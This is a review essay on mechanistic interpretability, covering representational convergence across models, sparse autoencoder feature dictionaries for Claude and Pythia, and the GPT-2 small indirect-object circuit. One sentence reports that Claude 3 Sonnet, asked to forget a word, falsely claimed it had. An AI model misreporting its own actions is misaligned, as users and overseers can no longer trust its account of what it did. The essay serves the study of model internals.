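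Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with $k$ set to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The researchers suggest that models are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", and named this hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

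### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why separately trained models might learn similar representations. First, each task rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a model that has to do many tasks well. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to reach it. Third, many representations fit the same data, but training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to be stronger in larger models.

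They also give a mathematical argument for why images and text could lead to the same kernel. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that do not. Under idealised conditions, the best such model satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction compares how often two observations occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one description, the fraction is the same for images and descriptions, and so is the kernel. Colours are consistent with this, since the way pixel colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as language models' vectors for colour words.

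Real captions do not correspond to images one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect these differences in information to limit how far models can converge.

### Translating embeddings without matched examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger claim about text models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for use in search. Different models usually produce incompatible vectors. If the two sets of vectors nevertheless form the same shape, one should be able to align them without knowing which vectors belong to the same text, much as one can align two unlabelled maps of the same coast.

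Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each model, with the two sets computed from different texts. It trains a network to translate between the two spaces through a shared one. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which forces the translations to resemble the target model's output. Further penalties push each vector to return to its starting point after a round trip and push the translation to preserve similarities between vectors. Removing any of these components reduced accuracy to about zero.

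A translation passed the test if it was closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to its vectors for 8,191 other texts. Between models with different underlying architectures, 82 to 100% of translations passed, compared with almost none of the untranslated vectors. The three models built on the same language model, BERT, already matched 99 to 100% of the time without translation, so those pairs are not good evidence of independent convergence.

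The training texts came from Wikipedia and search queries, but the translations also worked well on tweets, with an accuracy of at least 80% for all but one pair of models. Accuracy was much lower on medical records, ranging from 1 to 60% for models with different architectures. Translating to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, worked for 0 to 72% of texts. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

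This is still impressive evidence of shared geometry, because the method had no matched examples to learn from. But developers train embedding models to put texts with similar meanings close together, so we should expect some agreement. The vectors are also final outputs, so their similarity is weak evidence of similarity in the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers look for features.

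### Controls for the size of the models

Larger models are usually both better and wider, so a measure that favours wide models would produce a trend with capability even if nothing converged. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common measures have this flaw. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole tables of similarities after centring them:

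$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K\bar K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar L\bar L)}}$$

In a very wide model, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Each item is then similar only to itself, so the similarity tables of two unrelated models look alike. This false similarity grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples, which was as high as 8 in this experiment. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

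Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more layers the models have, the more likely it is that some pair gets a high score by chance. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model already have 768 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

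$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA) fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the corrected CKA scores with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Models therefore increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, a weaker claim than the Platonic representation hypothesis.

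### Controls for the size of the test set

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarser than it appears. An item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so they may be only vaguely related to it. In the example above, both models list the poodle as a neighbour of the cow because the set has no goat or bull. With many more animals to choose from, an image model might pick a cow in the same pose and a language model a cow of the same breed.

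Researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions and still counted ten neighbours. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, but identical representations would agree at any level of detail. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not lower every score to near zero. The overlap between images and text was also stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

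Better language models also no longer agreed more with vision models when the comparison used a million items and ten neighbours. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models. Recent models did not continue the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly did on two older measures of language ability.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Longer captions raised agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the correlation between the two models' full sets of pairwise distances was only 51 to 58% of the correlation between two vision models. By contrast, six language models that read the same captions agreed almost completely on how to arrange images within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

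For mechanistic interpretability, agreement between language models matters more than disagreement between text and image models, because a researcher who studies one language model usually wants to know whether the results apply to another. Language models still have a lot of geometry in common under the critics' controls.

The dispute about images and text is still open. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that newer language models do follow the trend when the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the correlation. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with alignment. Overlap between images and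 text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 within one medium. But the study again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so its results do not answer the objection about fine detail.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) defends the hypothesis on different grounds. A photograph and a caption are both noisy records of a scene, and noise in either lowers the measured alignment. The paper treats measured CKA as the product of the true alignment and a reliability factor for each medium. With made-up numbers, a true alignment of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7 for each medium would give a measured value of $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.39$. Most studies of images and text do not correct for this noise, so they may understate how similar the models are.

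### Similar geometry with different parts

Two models can have exactly the same geometry without having the same neurons. One network might have a neuron for each concept, while another stores the same concepts in a rotated copy of that space. Rotation doesn't change the similarities, so both measures would give a perfect score even though the second network's neurons are polysemantic.

The features are directions, and a rotation carries them from one network to the other, but the geometry alone does not determine which directions are the features, since it is the same for every set of axes. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that dictionary methods add the assumption that the underlying concepts are sparse, with only a few present in any input, which gives a reason to prefer some directions over others. Evidence for shared geometry is therefore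 evidence for shared features only if the sparsity assumption is also correct.

A high score can also come from a small part of the representation. Herbst and colleagues compressed the language models' vectors from between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions to about 100 and found that most of the alignment with vision models remained. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Two models could therefore agree on broad categories and still differ in most of their finer features.

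What a feature represents is also uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to dogs and sometimes to wolves, it might represent "dog" and respond to wolves by mistake, or it might represent "dog or wolf" and make no mistake. Statistical similarity between two networks is not enough to determine which interpretation is correct, so the paper recommends examining how a network uses a representation in a task.

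Matching activations do not establish that two networks share circuits, because different computations can produce the same activations at a given layer. Later layers can also use the same arrangement of activations in different ways, as some modular addition networks may do when they start from the same disc of points but produce different patterns of logits. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved compatibly although their internal representations did not line up.

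### Working with weak universality

Without universality, a researcher could still analyze one model, and understanding a single widely used model would be valuable even if none of the results carried over to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure" without universality.

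If universality holds only in its weak form, researchers could reuse what they know about a part's role, but not its location. For example, the number of the neuron that makes GPT-2 medium less certain won't help them find a similar neuron in another model, but they can search for one with large weights and almost no effect on the ranking of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the smaller GPT-2 and found a pair of neurons with opposite effects on certainty.

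Larger patterns may recur more reliably than single neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote groups of tokens become common after the middle layers, while neurons that suppress them are more common near the end of the network. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also reports that four small models that differed only in their seeds developed the same overall structure during training, although one part of it formed in different ways.

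Gurnee and colleagues argue that if universality is weak, and the details of low-level circuits differ in every model, then studying those circuits closely by hand makes less sense and automated methods would be a better use of researchers' time. They would still give priority to the parts that recur across models, which are probably more fundamental. Looking for neurons that recur can also help researchers find interpretable ones, since the universal neurons usually turned out to be understandable.

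Researchers can't use a probe or steering vector from one model in another without refitting or translating it. If they translate it, they would have to test the result on the kind of input that matters, because the embedding translations that worked on Wikipedia text often failed on medical records. A claim about language models in general that rests on one trained network needs checking on others trained with different seeds. Before comparing dictionary features across models, researchers need to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same model disagree. Otherwise, they could mistake variation in the method for a difference between models.

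## Feature dictionaries extracted from language models

To compare the features of two language models, researchers first need a list of the features in each, which they often get by training sparse autoencoders. This method builds several of the premises into a training procedure. If activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions, an algorithm that searches for such sums should find the features without anyone naming them in advance. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

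### What each part of the autoencoder assumes

The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each entry $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second layer, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ for each entry and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to minimise

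$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the language model.

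The decoder relies on the assumption that features are directions and that their contributions add up. The dictionary has more entries than the activation space has dimensions because researchers expect superposition. They add the penalty because they assume that only a few features are active at once. Without it, a large dictionary could reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept the encoder weak because they worried that stronger search methods would recover features that the language model itself can't access. The encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the model's own layers.

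Using a reconstruction loss means assuming that the largest parts of a vector matter most. The loss doesn't measure the model's output or whether a person can understand a dictionary entry, so researchers can use both as independent tests.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose a single feature is active with strength $s$ along a direction of length one. The autoencoder then chooses its estimate $f$ to minimise $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = s - \lambda/2$. Every estimate is too low, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappear. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms the results. An alternative design, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

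### An entry for Arabic script

The one-layer transformer had 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion of its activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations best match the entry's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

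The researchers picked this entry because they could check it automatically. To find out whether typical entries are as clear, one researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons look clear when judged only by the texts that activate them most, so the text samples covered the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

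They also had Claude write a description of each feature and use it to predict which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Up to 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. Dead entries, which never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million live entries.

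An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another entry responded to errors in code. It was active on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose.

To rate such entries, Claude 3 Opus scored how well about 1,000 activating texts per entry matched a proposed description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Texts that activated an entry strongly matched its description very well, but those that activated it weakly matched less well. The bridge entry, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The four entries in this test were chosen for their straightforward meanings, but randomly chosen entries also scored higher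 than randomly chosen neurons.

The researchers then steered the model by fixing an entry's strength at an artificial value. At ten times its usual maximum, the bridge entry made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A high value for the code-error entry made the model report an error in correct code, while a strongly negative value made it predict the output faulty code would have given without the bug. An entry for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

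These effects are specific enough to show that the directions roughly match their descriptions. But several of the values lie far outside the model's normal range, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what the entries do in ordinary use. Ablation is better evidence of this because it removes an entry at its natural strength. When the model had to complete "John feels" after John had said that he wanted to be alone, the two entries that contributed most to predicting "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness.

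### Splitting and absorption

An entry in a small dictionary often splits into several entries in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the dictionaries recover the model's own features, a larger dictionary should instead keep the entries of a smaller one and add new ones.

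Bricken and colleagues traced one such case in detail. Their 512-entry dictionary has one entry for base64, a format that writes data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary has three. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fires on base64 strings that decode into readable text.

The split between letters and digits reflects a real difference in what the model should predict. The tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise groups of similar features. On that view, splitting is harmless, and a small dictionary describes the same features in less detail.

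Absorption is a worse problem because it makes an entry's apparent meaning wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues in which a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", and the first may not activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" by a direction $u$ and "lion" by a direction $v$, at right angles and both of length one. On the word "lion" its activation is $u + v$. A dictionary with entries along $u$ and $v$ needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second entry points along $u + v$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation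 perfectly, so training favors the second, in which the "starts with L" entry is inactive on "lion".

The dictionary's list is misleading in this example, even though the premise about directions is true by construction. A researcher who used the first entry to detect words starting with L would miss exactly the words that have their own entries.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

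Paulo and Belrose tested whether the method gives the same result twice. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of entries were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B.

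Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest entry in the other dictionary responded to something else. Each training run therefore misses some meaningful features that another run finds. On average, though, entries shared by more dictionaries were easier to interpret.

With nine dictionaries instead of two, about 35% of the entries in a given dictionary still had no match in any of the others. If every entry had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only about 1% would have had no match in the other eight. Some entries must therefore recur in almost every dictionary and others in almost none.

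The amount of overlap between dictionaries depends on the design of the autoencoder. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty had more entries in common than TopK dictionaries, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of entries were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding entries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not a universal list of the features the model uses.

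Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random seed. Features from the first transformer had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts in the second's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Where matches were poor, the transformers might have learned different features, or the two dictionaries might have divided up the same features differently.

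### The case for one true list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the disagreements are compatible with a single underlying list of features. They assume that the model has $M$ features, of which at most $K$ are active on any input, and that these can be recovered from the activation vector. If every combination of $K$ features occurs in a sufficiently varied way, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries would need at least $2K$ active entries on some inputs.

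For example, a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else, which requires a second new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would cover both cases with no more vocabulary and shorter descriptions.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove a "recovery principle". Under suitable conditions, and with the right level of sparsity, a small dictionary recovers the most common features in its training data, and a larger one recovers more of them. Common features should therefore persist as dictionaries grow, and broad features that split into narrower ones should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both.

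They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in the dictionaries of all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, produced no shared features in most cases. For word prefixes, places and species, the largest or second-largest dictionaries were best at recovering both broad and narrow features. In some cases a broad feature faded at medium sizes and then returned, as the theory predicts.

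This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary's common entries are not just accidents of training. It fits the seed experiments, in which some entries recur almost every time. But the theorem assumes that the list exists, so the evidence for the list comes from the predictions. A list of patterns in the text could produce some of the same results, since a very common word would probably get an entry in dictionaries of any size. The tests also cover the outputs of embedding models, whose training already favours an orderly arrangement of texts. The internal activations of a model that predicts text may be less orderly.

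### High scores on random networks

Researchers can train a dictionary on a network with randomized weights to separate what a model has learned from patterns in its input. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and repeated the analysis. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some networks had their weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same overall magnitude as the trained ones. In another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input carried no consistent information.

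A language model wrote a description for each of 100 entries per dictionary, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar vectors whenever it appears, so a dictionary can give that token its own entry. A description such as "responds to the word *file*" is easy to write and check. A high interpretability score shows that an entry's activations are predictable, but not that the network had to learn anything to produce them.

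Heap and colleagues say that some dictionary entries clearly come from learned computation, that the scores are useful but insufficient, and that a dictionary for a random network may correctly describe the simple things that network does. Among the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

The trained and random networks did differ on one measure Heap and colleagues calculated, the spread of each entry's activation over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks the entries mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The Claude 3 Sonnet entry for errors in code fires on many different mistakes in several languages, so it would be hard to explain as an artefact of this kind.

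### What the dictionaries leave out

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, they kept 94.5%. They warn that such percentages can mislead, because each further gain may take many more features.

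Some of the missing part is concepts too rare for the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They found that a concept usually gets its own entry once its frequency in the training data reaches about one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Finding every feature this way would take more computing power than training the language model did.

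A dictionary with no entry for a concept can still represent it by combining other entries. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But the part of an activation vector that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also affect the model's output. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than a random error of the same size did. This is a demanding comparison, because models are fairly robust to small random disturbances, but it shows that the reconstruction error falls disproportionately in directions that influence the model's predictions.

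Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these losses matter in practice. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. Linear probes on the original activations did very well. Probes that used dictionary features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

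This is evidence against using dictionaries to build detectors when labelled examples are plentiful, but not against the premise that concepts are directions. The probe that outperformed the dictionary was itself a single direction, so harmful intent was linearly readable, and the dictionary had failed to preserve it well enough.

Templeton and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with dictionary features doing better, when they had only a few examples. They built directions by subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones. They couldn't interpret these directions, which usually failed to steer the model as intended even where dictionary features succeeded. Together, the two results suggest that a dictionary is more useful for finding a concept than for measuring one the researcher can already label.

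### Useful features and a complete description

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith disputes the claim that features are all there is to a model, but doesn't dispute that they are useful. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet show that features are useful, but not that a complete list of them would explain the model. A dictionary of sensible entries could still omit anything the model does without a separate, meaningful direction for it.

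Bricken and colleagues had raised the similar question of whether models are made of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, although they thought the match between their two transformers favoured the first answer.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state what must be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list four for sparse autoencoders: the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative, the features don't break down into simpler ones, each feature represents one concept, and together the features include everything that matters to the behaviour.

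A researcher might claim that Claude 3 Sonnet predicts an error message because its code-error feature is active. Steering along this feature's direction can produce error messages. But another dictionary might divide the same part of activation space into separate entries for typing mistakes and invalid inputs, and either description could fit the steering result. The researcher could test the claim by training several dictionaries from different seeds and checking whether each has an entry that responds to the same errors and has the same effect.

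Lin and Liu examined ten papers, and none had a section on its identification assumptions. Five presented a measure of success, such as a successful intervention, as causal support without discussing what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't describe the whole field. A second check covered 30 papers, but the two people who classified them used only titles, abstracts and publication details. They agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

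Lin and Liu also overstate how much the dictionary papers left unsaid. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computation. But they didn't connect each limit to the causal claims that depend on it. Making that connection is the more useful part of Lin and Liu's proposal.

Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the assumptions fail. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one, and that the larger dictionary's features could be broken down further. The first finding is weak evidence, since Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that a larger dictionary will contain new features. The second is more serious because it suggests that the dictionary's features are not the simplest units.

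### When a dictionary fails but the premise holds

A defender of feature dictionaries can accept that they are not unique, since two different dictionaries can both be useful if they point researchers to directions they can then test. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer, and when the researchers increased its strength, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers had not expected that feature to matter and would probably not have trained a probe for it.

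This defence works for exploration, but not for checking a whole model for dangerous features. That check requires a list with nothing important missing, and a dangerous feature could appear in one run and not in the next.

A poor dictionary also does not show that the model has no features, because the method can miss features that exist. Othello-GPT is a good test because researchers already know that linear probes can recover the board state and that the model uses the directions the probes find. When Robert Aizi trained a sparse autoencoder on a model of this kind in 2024, it found only nine of 180 board features.

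A dictionary can also succeed where the simplest version of the premise is false, so its success doesn't prove that version true. The ten entries that reproduce Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting curve all have sensible descriptions, but they obscure the fact that the model rotates the whole curve. More entries would reproduce the curve more accurately but make the rotation harder to see.

The part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is a better place to look for evidence against the premise. If improved dictionaries keep shrinking this remainder, it was probably due to a limit of the method. If some of it remains with every dictionary built from fixed directions, and removing it harms the model's predictions, researchers would have found a part of the computation that sums of such directions do not describe. They would still have to work out its structure,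 since a curve that needs many dictionary entries would leave a similar remainder to a code that stores information by magnitude.

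## Circuits traced in GPT-2 and Claude

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which even a complete list of its features would not explain. They assume that a behaviour runs through a small part of the network that they can separate from the rest. In image classifiers, researchers traced circuits through the weights between neighbouring layers. Transformers require different methods because their parts can affect each other across many layers and between token positions.

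### Two heads that continue a repeated phrase

An attention head has one matrix that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies from there. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the head at position $i$ computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(h_i^\top W_{QK}\,h_j\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,h_j$$

where $h_i$ is the residual stream at that position, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $o_i$ is the vector that the head adds to the stream.

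Elhage and colleagues described a simple circuit of two such heads in 2021. Suppose a text begins "Nora Finch opened the window, and then Nora", with one token per word. In an early layer, a *previous token head* at "Finch" attends one position back and adds the information that the previous token was "Nora". In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Nora" gives a high score to any position that carries this information. That position is "Finch", so the head copies "Finch" and raises its probability as the next word. The two heads have to be in different layers because the second uses the first's output.

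This account doesn't depend on the meaning of the words, so the circuit should also work on nonsense. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interpretability in the Wild* on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (the first number is the layer) attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raised its score, as predicted.

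### Finding the name that appears once

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain a more natural behaviour, which they call indirect object identification. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm solves this task by listing the names so far, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the remaining one.

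The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names and measured the logit difference, Mary's score minus John's. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
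|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
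| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads do something different here than in the Nora Finch example. Their output gives later heads the position of the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Studying a head in one setting therefore doesn't show everything it does.

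The negative name movers are odder because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

### Working backwards from the answer

Ordinary patching swaps a head's output and lets every later part of the network respond. If the model's answer changes, the head may have affected it directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these cases with path patching, which swaps the head's output only where one chosen target receives it and holds the other heads at their original values. The swapped-in activations came from the same sentence with its names replaced by three unrelated ones, so they kept the grammar but lost the information about which name was repeated.

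The researchers started at the output and found three heads that directly raised the logit difference. These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they applied each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix to 1,000 names. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

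Next they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They then repeated the search one step further back and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", its position, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The results nearly fit a sum of two separate effects:

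$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is $1$ for the original signal and $-1$ for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is $0$ for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This match supports the account much better than a list of important heads would, because the formula predicts how much the model's preference will change.

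If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause more wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of repeating the name without knowing the circuit.

### Three scores for one circuit

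Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing duplicate. If a network runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, a researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ to respond alike when both lose the same set of heads $K$:

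$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

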